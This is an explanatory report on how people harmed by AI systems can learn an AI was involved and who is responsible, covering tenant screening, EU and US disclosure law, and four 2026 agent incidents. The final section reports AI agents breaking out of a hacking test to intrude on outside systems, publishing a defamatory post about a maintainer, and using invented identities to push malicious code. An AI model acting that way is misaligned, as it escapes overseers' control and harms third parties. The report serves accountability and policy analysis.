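# How people harmed by an AI system can find out that it was involved and who is responsible

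## What stands between a person harmed by an AI system and a remedy?

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a benefit. They also use AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, such as sending messages or changing files. Mistakes by these systems often harm outsiders, meaning people or organisations affected by a system who are neither its users nor its customers. An outsider who wants redress, such as a correction, a reversal or compensation, first has to learn that an AI system was involved and then find the company responsible for it. Both tasks are hard in the European Union and the United States, partly because one system usually involves several companies.

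### A refused tenant

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a flat, and the landlord enters her name and income on a tenant-screening company's website. The company's software gathers her credit history and court records, adds instructions, and sends everything to a language model, an AI model that reads and writes text. Another company trained the model, which runs on a cloud company's servers. The model returns a summary and a score of 38 out of 100. The landlord sees the score with the word "decline" beside it and lets the flat to someone else. The woman gets a two-line email saying her application did not meet the screening criteria. She does not know that her file contains an eviction case against another woman with the same name.

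*AI + Tenant Screening* (2026), an overview by the advocacy group The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, cites researchers who found hundreds of US federal lawsuits over this kind of error, in which automated screening reports matched an applicant to someone else's records. In the invented case, the screening company's search may have matched on the name alone, or the model may have merged two people when it wrote the summary. The landlord could also have caught the mistake by opening the full file and noticing a different date of birth.

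The landlord is the *operator*, the person or organisation that puts the system to use. The screening company is the *vendor*, which sells a product or service built on a model, and the company that trained the model is the *model developer*. European law has two other sets of names for these roles. Under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, a *provider* develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a *deployer* is the operator. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sorts companies by what they do with personal data. A *controller* decides why and how to use the data, a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a *subprocessor* is a company, often a cloud host, that the processor hires to handle the data.

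| Company | What it controls | What it knows | Role under the AI Act | Role under the GDPR, as the contracts would probably put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord (operator) | The decision and the lowest acceptable score | The tenant's name, her score and the recommendation | Deployer | Controller |
| Screening vendor | The search for records, the instructions to the model, the scale of the score | The full file and the model's answer | Provider of the screening system | Processor |
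| Model developer | The model, its training and its updates | The text that arrives through the vendor's account | Provider of a general-purpose model, with separate duties | Subprocessor |
| Cloud company | The servers | Its customer's account and the volume of use | None, as a mere host | Subprocessor |

The vendor is the provider under the AI Act, so it has duties over the system's design. If it is a processor under the GDPR, it would act only on the landlord's instructions, and the landlord would answer first for the tenant's data despite never having seen the instructions given to the model. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes the same mismatch across the market for AI services. Customers are likely to be controllers even when they cannot inspect the service they buy. Sellers typically claim in their contracts to be processors,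 even where they use customers' data to improve their own products and are therefore probably controllers for that use. The EU's Court of Justice gives the facts more weight than the contract. In the invented case, the vendor chooses which records to gather, which suggests that it is a controller. But that argument can help the tenant only if somebody sues or a regulator investigates.

A company's legal role can also change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company further down the chain becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system, a category with heavier duties under the AI Act, if it substantially modifies that system. In the United States, a vendor may dispute that a law covers it at all. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, some screening companies have argued that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, does not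 cover them because they are not housing providers.

Tenants see almost nothing of how they are screened. For *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California. Almost two-thirds of the landlords had received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. When asked which company had screened them, only 3% of renters named a screening company, while 76% named their landlord or property manager. TechEquity counts those 76% as mistaken. Some may have been right, since landlords can check references themselves, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

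A real case resembled the invented one. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, reports that Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, received an email in 2021 saying that a "third-party service" had denied her a flat in Massachusetts. She appealed with references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time. The management company replied that it took no appeals and could not override the screening result. When Louis sued the screening company, SafeRent Solutions, its lawyers argued that it should not be liable because it left the final decision to landlords. Each company thus treated the decision as the other's. The judge declined to dismiss the discrimination claims on the basis of SafeRent's argument, and SafeRent settled without admitting fault.

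### From harm to remedy

A person in the tenant's position has to take four steps: notice the harm and the AI system's part in it, identify the responsible party, reach a body that can act (the company, a regulator or a court), and get a remedy.

Sociologists of law described a similar path long before automated screening. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) traces how an unnoticed injury becomes a legal dispute through *naming*, in which a person recognises an experience as injurious, *blaming*, in which the person attributes it to someone else's fault, and *claiming*, in which the person asks whoever seems responsible for a remedy. A claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects it in whole or in part, and delay can amount to rejection. For example, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation took it for granted for years that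 they would have trouble breathing, and asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they stopped accepting this as normal. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat argued that most injuries drop out at these early stages and never reach an institution.

Noticing corresponds to naming but is harder, because the tenant cannot see the false record and the score behind the refusal. She knows only that she lost the flat, and she may blame her own credit history. That would probably end the matter, because, as Felstiner and colleagues point out, people who blame themselves are less likely to regard an experience as injurious or to complain about it.

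Identifying the responsible party also takes more than blaming. A person can blame the wrong party and still have a grievance, but a complaint about an AI system has to reach someone who can change the outcome. If the tenant blames only the landlord, she has someone to complain to, but the landlord may be unable to correct the vendor's file. Claiming covers only part of the third step, since the person may need to go past the company to a regulator or a court.

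Felstiner and colleagues concluded that cheaper courts and free legal advice help people who already know they have a grievance, and may leave everyone else further behind. A complaints office for AI harms would have the same defect if the people who got the two-line email never learned that they had anything to complain about. It would also be hard to count these people, because asking someone about an injury they have not noticed can make them notice it. Researchers can sometimes use documents instead, such as loan papers that show which house buyers got unfair terms. Screening files could serve the same purpose, but the vendor holds them.

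The last step is obtaining a remedy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) treats recognition of a harm as the precondition of any redress and distinguishes four kinds. *Recourse* stops the harm, *repair* returns the person to their earlier position, *reparation* compensates them, and *prevention* keeps the harm from occurring. The SafeRent settlement provided money and some prevention. The company may no longer include its score in reports on applicants with housing vouchers, and an outside party that the plaintiffs accept must validate any new score. The settlement did not give Louis the flat, and she had moved to one that cost $200 more in a less desirable area.

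Errors are especially hard to put right in housing because the correction has to come quickly. According to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, a refused applicant in the United States has to get the report from the screening company and ask for a correction, and the company has 30 days to respond. By then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else. A corrected file would help the tenant in the invented case only with later applications.

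### How far each company can see

Some organisations build their own AI systems instead of relying on a chain of companies, as Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. A complaint to one of these organisations at least reaches the people who built the system. The argument by Cobbe and colleagues is about chains like the tenant's.

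When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. This older difficulty, known as the "problem of many hands", concerned people inside an organisation, or software that one company assembled from other companies' parts. AI now commonly reaches its users as a service. The developer keeps the model, runs it on its own or rented machines, and can change it after a vendor has built a product on it. Each company therefore controls its own component for as long as the product is in use, and typically none controls the whole. The chain of systems may differ from one use to the next, because one system's output can decide which other system receives the data.

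This leads to what Cobbe and colleagues call the *accountability horizon*, the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. A company generally knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners. The tenant's landlord knows the vendor and might find the model developer's name in the vendor's terms. The model developer knows the vendor but may not know that a particular request concerned a flat. Judging the risk of the whole system requires knowing how the model was made and how the landlord uses the score, and often no company knows both.

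Confidentiality is only part of the reason a company may be unaware of a risk in an AI system it uses, so openness alone would not solve the problem. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the supplier that created the risk may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when the components work together. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, give an example from hiring. Software that extracts facts from CVs may show no bias when tested alone but still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cut-off score. They argue that even if every company cooperated, no single one could see enough to audit the whole system. Their evidence is a review of earlier studies and three laws, which supports the idea that combining components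 can contribute to discrimination but does not show how often this happens.

The company that uses an AI system can blame an upstream supplier, and the supplier can reply that the fault lies in how its customer built the model into a product. Hopkins and colleagues warn that harmed people may go from one technical support channel to another without result.

The horizon does the most damage where a claimant must show which company was at fault, so the legal responsibility of each role matters as much as the technology. A review of the Cobbe paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, accepts that it may be impossible to say which company, or which combination of companies, caused a given output. It adds that lawmakers have dealt with harms caused by several parties before. Under joint and several liability, for instance, an injured person can recover the whole loss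 from any one of the responsible parties, who then divide the cost among themselves. A tenant with such a right would need to find only one liable company in the chain. Cobbe and colleagues also do not claim that all the companies are equally responsible, since some supply support that makes no meaningful difference to the result.

### A stranger and an AI agent

The tenant at least knows who the landlord is. She applied to a named person, who used data about her to make a decision about her, and each of those facts can help her bring a legal claim.

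An AI agent can harm people who have no relationship with its operator or developers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's online service with requests. Suppose the service belongs to a small shop. The shop has no contract with the agent's operator, the vendor of the agent software or the model developer. Nobody has made a decision about the shop that its owner could appeal. The owner sees a flood of traffic and may not realise that an AI agent is causing it.

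Even a shop owner who suspects an agent must still establish which system acted and which person or organisation was running it, a problem called *attribution*. Chocron and colleagues show that the evidence is split between the shop and the company that hosts the model. Neither can link the agent's actions to a customer account without the other. The shop has the traffic records, but these identify neither the model nor the account behind it. The hosting company has logs tied to an account, but it cannot see what the agent did in the outside world, and it has no efficient way to use the shop's complaint to find the right session among many. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was in the shop's position in 2026, when an agent from an OpenAI test broke into its systems.

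Human attackers also hide, and Chocron and colleagues concede that ordinary investigation using platform records, payment trails and court orders is enough for individual incidents. They worry about volume, because each case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations, while agents can cause incidents at machine speed. A small shop that lost a day's sales is unlikely to get such an inquiry. And if the operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside host has logs to search.

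Designers of AI agents have mostly focused on the person who gives the instructions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined which safeguards were described in 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and have it reviewed. That one was a general design proposal, unconnected to any running agent. The study has limits, since one researcher did the main coding of the documents and companies may have procedures they don't publish. But an unpublished procedure is of little use to a harmed person, who would have to know which company to ask before learning that it existed.

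## When must someone be told that an automated system helped decide about them?

Neither the European Union nor the United States gives people a general right to be told that an automated system helped decide about them. Instead, there are several narrower duties to disclose, some of which apply when a company collects personal data and others only after a refusal. Most depend on the type of decision or on how much a human took part in it. Few require disclosing the vendor's name, which an outsider often needs to get an error corrected.

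| Duty | Who informs the person, and when | What triggers it | What the notice must contain | Does it name the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller, when it collects the data, or usually within a month if the data come from elsewhere | Use of personal data | Purposes, recipients and rights, plus the logic of any decision that is solely automated | Only if the vendor is itself a controller |
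| AI Act, Article 26(11), from 2 December 2027 | The deployer, with no set deadline | A listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision | That the person is subject to the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 50, since 2 August 2026 | The provider or deployer, by the first contact | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | That AI is involved | No |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Whoever used the report, after the refusal | A refusal based partly or wholly on a consumer report | The reporting company's details, the right to a free copy and to dispute errors | Yes, if the vendor compiled the report |
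| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender, usually within 30 days | A refusal of credit | The main reasons, or the right to ask for them | No |
| Colorado, before use | The operator, often by a public posting | A system that will "materially influence" a decision | That the operator uses such a system, and how to learn more | No |
| Colorado, after an adverse outcome | The operator, within 30 days | A system that did "materially influence" the decision | The system's role, the person's rights, how to ask for details | On request |
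| California, from 1 January 2027 | The business, before or when it collects the data | A system that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | How the system works, the right to opt out | No |

### Notices in the European Union

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a controller that collects data from a person must tell her at that moment who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive it and what rights she has. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a credit agency or a court. The controller must then also disclose the source and the categories of data, no later than the first time it passes the data on. It may skip the Article 14 notice in some cases, such as when informing people would take disproportionate effort. Both articles let the controller describe recipients by category, so it can write "screening services" instead of naming a company.

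An ordinary privacy notice of this kind need not mention an algorithm. Articles 13 and 14 require the notice to disclose automated decision-making only if the controller makes decisions restricted by Article 22, which are those based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The notice must then give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. A landlord who looks at a score and then refuses the applicant could argue that a human decided, and leave the software out of the notice.

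In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Having a person make the final decision is therefore not always enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The case concerned scores that predict whether people will pay, and courts still have to decide how much reliance counts as strong.

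These notices all concern the collection of data. The GDPR does not require anyone to tell a refused applicant that an automated system contributed to the refusal. She may have a right to an explanation or to her records, but she has to ask for them.

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Annex III includes uses in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. This duty reaches much further than the GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, because it also covers systems that only assist a human decision-maker. However, the article sets no deadline or form for the notice, and a deployer can comply without naming the vendor. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system in the workplace.

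This duty was due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most other duties for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the postponed uses.

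Some people will wait longer because systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model rather than each copy, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy by then can keep selling the same design to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefits claimant might therefore wait until 2030, and a tenant whose landlord uses unchanged private software might never receive this notice. It is debatable whether a new language model underneath the software would count as a significant change.

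Article 50, by contrast, already applies, as the law firm Cobalt notes in its account of the new timetable. Providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, and must label deepfakes. The only grace period was for machine-readable marks on generated content, which providers of older systems had to add by 2 December 2026. The provider of a chatbot that takes a tenant's application must therefore make sure she knows it is an AI system, but Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her about the software that scores her afterwards.

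### Notices in the United States

American law has required notices after refusals since the 1970s. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who refuses a person credit, insurance, a job or a home partly or wholly because of a consumer report must tell her so. A consumer report is a file that a company compiles about someone's credit, character or past conduct for use in such decisions, and tenant-screening reports generally qualify. The notice must include the reporting company's name and contact details, a statement that this company did not make the decision, and an explanation of her rights to get a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute any errors. Employers must give her the report before they act on it.

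These requirements are the same whether or not AI was used. The notice must name the vendor whether a clerk compiled the report by hand or a language model wrote it, but the notice need not mention an algorithm.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must usually respond within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender does not have to identify the company behind its scoring software. The Act rarely helps tenants, because an ordinary lease is generally not credit.

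The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an operator to give clear notice of a covered automated system before using it. A prominent public posting is enough, such as a link on the page where people apply. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It replaces an earlier state AI law that never came into operation.

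The more useful notice follows an adverse outcome, which can be a refusal or much worse terms. Within 30 days, the operator must explain in plain language the decision, the system's part in it, the person's rights to correct wrong data and seek human review, and how to ask for more information. Someone who asks is entitled to the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied these details. Colorado's definition of "developer" includes companies that sell a system, so the answer would identify the screening vendor. It probably would not identify the company that trained the language model, particularly if that company did not know its model was part of a screening product.

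The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, is much more specific. Operators would have to give the principal reasons for the outcome, disclose any score, and identify the data behind it, naming every source, including courts and data brokers. An operator that could not explain how the system influenced the decision would be in breach. A vendor that builds a third party's language model into its product would have to obtain the model developer's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it to customers.

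These details may still change. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules a hearing for 26 October and final rules before 1 January 2027. The attorney general's department issued an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that operators would still have to name their data sources. The attorney general has said early enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

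A lawsuit makes the starting date less certain. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the earlier Colorado law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the case could delay its replacement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended. It is unclear whether the suspension covers the replacement law. The attorney general has continued to prepare rules for 1 January, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

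California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's privacy law, start on the same day as Colorado's. In Zweifel-Keegan's comparison, California requires the fuller notice beforehand. The business must explain which categories of data affect the output, how it uses that output, what any human involved does, and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their data and what it produced. But the rules apply only to businesses with about $28 million or more in annual revenue, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no size threshold and includes non-profit organisations, so its rules are more likely to cover a tenant with a small landlord.

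### Public registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, so people can learn about a system without being notified personally. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Entries typically give the system's purpose and the department responsible. Many also describe the data and the role of staff, and some name the supplier.

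A person who has lost a benefit could use such a register to find out whether her city scores claimants for fraud, but not whether the system scored her, because the entries describe systems rather than individual decisions. A missing entry is weak evidence that a system is not in use, since officials decide which tools to list and the Dutch national register began with voluntary entries. The American inventories leave out sensitive areas such as intelligence work. None of these registers lists private landlords, employers or banks as users.

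The AI Act will add an EU-wide database of high-risk systems. Providers must register their systems, and public bodies must register the systems they use, but private deployers need not. Policing and migration systems are listed in a section closed to the public. Providers must also register systems whose use is listed in Annex III but which they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. In 2026 the European Union kept this duty but shortened the entry, so providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they offer the system. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but outsiders have less information for deciding whether to challenge the exemption.

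### What the refused tenant would learn

Suppose the woman who was refused a flat because of a namesake's eviction case lives in an EU country. The landlord owed her an Article 13 notice when she applied, but could lawfully have described the recipients of her data only as "screening services", without naming the vendor. Because the vendor then gathered court and credit records from other sources, she was also owed an Article 14 notice. The vendor had to send that notice under its own name by the time it delivered the report if it is a controller, but the duty was the landlord's if the vendor is a processor. Whether she learns the vendor's name may therefore depend on the vendor's role, which is disputed, and she can hardly raise that issue before she knows the vendor exists.

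The landlord followed the software's recommendation. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a court might well treat the score as an automated decision. If so, the notice should have explained how the scoring worked. The person scored would have a good argument, but could make it only after finding out about the score.

The AI Act would not help her before December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards. Annex III does not mention tenant screening, but it lists systems that assess creditworthiness, and the Act's preamble gives access to housing as one reason for including them. A tenant score that draws on credit history is probably covered, while one that relies only on court records might not be. Even if the score is covered, the exemption for older systems could apply.

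In Colorado, the two-line email would probably have broken existing federal law because it did not name the screening company. A proper notice would have let her request her file, see the other woman's eviction and dispute it. From 2027, state law will probably also require that she be told an automated system took part. The August draft would require the landlord to tell her the score of 38 and the records behind it.

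However, the same draft has an exception that could remove most of this for tenants. An operator that must send a federal notice about a consumer report may use it to satisfy the state duty if it adds instructions for requesting details and an explanation of the person's rights. The added text need not include the score or the principal reasons. The draft's example of a full notice about a rental deposit assumes that the landlord has sent no federal notice. So the tenant, who was refused because of a screening report, might learn the system's name by following a link and get the score only by requesting her data. Crenshaw wants the final rules to drop the duty to disclose scores even in response to such requests, arguing that people could use the scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. One tenant's score would reveal very little about a model, although a large collection of scores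 might reveal more.

### People who get no notice

The operator usually judges for itself whether a duty applies. If it decides that its software played too small a part in a decision to require notice, the person affected isn't told and has no reason to question that judgment. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties. The state's General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department to work on the new law, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. With those resources, the office is unlikely to find many missing notices unless people complain, which they are unlikely to do if they never received a notice.

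The thresholds differ a great deal. California's rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A signature alone does not meet this test, but an outsider cannot tell from a refusal letter whether such a review took place. Colorado's law applies if the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, calls this threshold significantly lower than California's and asks for tighter rules.

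Much depends on how Colorado interprets "materially influence". According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, regulators asked the public to help them choose between two tests. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, favoured the second test and asked regulators to add that evidence of a fixed rule, such as a minimum credit score, should count against a finding of influence. It argues that in high-volume lending the fixed rule often decides the case and the software merely applies it.

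According to Crenshaw, the interim draft adopted the second test. It presumes that the output influenced the decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed with it. The operator can rebut this presumption by showing that it applied a consistent cut-off or independently reviewed substantial information. A landlord who refuses everyone with an eviction record might therefore argue that this rule, not the score, decided the tenant's case. The landlord might then not have to give her state notice of the system that supplied the record, even though the record was false. The federal notice would then be her main protection.

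Crenshaw makes the opposite complaint. A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons, yet the presumption treats that agreement as influence. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but the operator knows what its reviewer read and the applicant does not, so it makes sense to ask the operator for the evidence.

Other people fall outside the rules because of the kind of tool or the sector. Colorado's law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The tenant's harm may have come from such a summary, and if the vendor had sold it without a score, Colorado's notice duties might not have applied. The law also excludes fraud prevention and advertising. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as already complying. Most health-care organisations need only give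 patients a general notice about advanced technologies, with more detail if a system decides on financial help.

Many people are harmed without being the subject of a decision. The tenant's partner and children lose the flat too, but the notice goes to the applicant. A person who never sees an advertisement for a home because of automated targeting receives no refusal. The shop that an AI agent floods with requests is in an even weaker position, because no chatbot spoke to its owner and, if the shop is a company, the GDPR does not treat information about the business itself as personal data. Connecticut is a small exception. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 employers there have had to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved, and this disclosure can reach workers whom no system scored.

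### Cost and unread notices

Business groups object mainly to the work involved. Crenshaw argues that a firm handling many applications cannot trace every piece of data through its vendors and the data brokers behind them, and wants firms to be allowed to disclose categories such as "public records" instead. Crenshaw also complains in the letter that Colorado has published no cost estimate, and asks for at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups at the October hearing, and concerns about conflicts with existing laws.

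Some of these costs are real, especially for a small landlord who bought the screening service to avoid this kind of work. The attorney general's office has asked for views on how to divide the duties when operators rely on a vendor's tool, according to Ogletree (2026), a law firm that represents employers. The vendor is better placed to trace the records because it chose where to search. Naming only a category, such as "public records", would cost less but would be of little use to the tenant, who would not know which court's files to check for the other woman's case. Adding the name of the system and its vendor to a notice the law already requires should cost far less than tracing the data.

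The other objection is that nobody reads notices. There is good evidence that people skip standard terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Colorado's posted notice and the GDPR's privacy notices will probably go mostly unread too. People see them before anything has gone wrong, and they learn almost nothing from a line about automated systems if nearly every application page carries it.

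A notice after a refusal is different because it reaches someone who has just lost something and wants to know why. It can also help a legal aid office, which might see the same vendor in fifty refusals and find a pattern that no single applicant could see. EPIC, a privacy group, and other consumer organisations asked Colorado for stronger rules at the same hearing.

A legal duty to name the vendor does not guarantee that people will know the name. Federal law has long required landlords to name the screening company when they reject an applicant based on its report, yet hardly any of the renters in TechEquity's survey named one. Many of them had presumably been accepted and were not entitled to a notice, so the survey does not show how often landlords fail to send one or how often tenants fail to read it.

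## How did outsiders learn in 2026 that an AI agent had acted against them?

A stranger harmed by an AI agent gets no refusal notice, and has to work out what happened or wait for the people behind the agent to explain it. Four cases became public in 2026. A volunteer programmer knew from the start that an AI agent had attacked him but could not find out who ran it. An AI company recognised that an agent had broken into its systems but did not know whose. In another case, two organisations learned of intrusions only when the company responsible contacted them. In the fourth, a student caught malicious code but thought he was arguing with people.

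### An agent without a known owner

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code, and he rejected it because matplotlib requires the involvement of a human who understands the change. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent behind the account then searched the internet for information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

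He could easily tell that the account was an AI because it identified itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, also noticed that its profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which OpenClaw's followers use.

Finding the owner was much harder. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. OpenClaw has no central operator that could look up the account or switch the agent off. So Shambaugh appealed publicly to the owner, offering anonymity and asking which model the agent used and what instructions it had. He also asked readers to check if they weren't sure whether the agent was theirs.

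The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a later post, Shambaugh reports that the operator described the project as a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software with very little supervision. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Even if one of those companies had agreed to search its records for Shambaugh, it would have found only some of the agent's activity.

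The operator could post on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that they controlled the agent. The rest of the operator's account is hard to check. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. He found a few clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

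The same week, Shambaugh had a dispute with a publisher he could identify, the news site Ars Technica, which had covered the story using quotations he never wrote. He asked for a correction, and the site took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. Meanwhile, the agent's post was persuading readers, and about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

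### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems earlier that week. Using AI, the company reconstructed the intrusion in hours from more than 17,000 recorded events. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model powered the agent or who was running it.

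Learning even this much took unusual resources. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then used an open model on its own machines. A small business would probably have struggled to do the same.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, having broken out of an internal test of their hacking abilities. According to a later technical report by OpenAI, it had written to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside its research systems led OpenAI to investigate, but at first it saw no connection with Hugging Face.

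The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face also said its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The server name therefore gave Hugging Face a strong clue of its own, although it is unclear when the company noticed it. The name would not have proved who was behind the attack, since an outside attacker could have taken over an OpenAI machine. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that Hugging Face reportedly suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. The case fits what Chocron and colleagues describe, since Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half of the evidence.

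OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a run of the same test, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

During the incident, the agents also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of those services. It did not promise to notify the account holders, who would have to rely on the services to warn them.

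### Intrusions that nobody noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

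Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing and might never have found out without the review. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Other people may have been affected too. In one incident, code from the test ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a company on Anthropic's list. Anthropic says it notified that company and the public registry that had hosted the code, but does not mention the owners of the other 14 systems.

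Another company, Irregular, which tests AI models, supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew until the review. Anthropic says both could have checked the connections and records more carefully, but it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

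That is a commitment to repair the testing process, not an acceptance of legal liability towards the three organisations. The words "as if" also leave open how much of the responsibility is Irregular's. Irregular started its own investigation and promised a white paper. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular as saying that such discoveries demonstrate the need for rigorous testing. An organisation that discovered the intrusion by itself would have had no obvious way to learn that either company was involved.

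### A student who thought he was arguing with people

While Anthropic was reviewing its records, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running its own cybersecurity test. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

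Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted that the change was safe. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He tested the code in isolation, with help from Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

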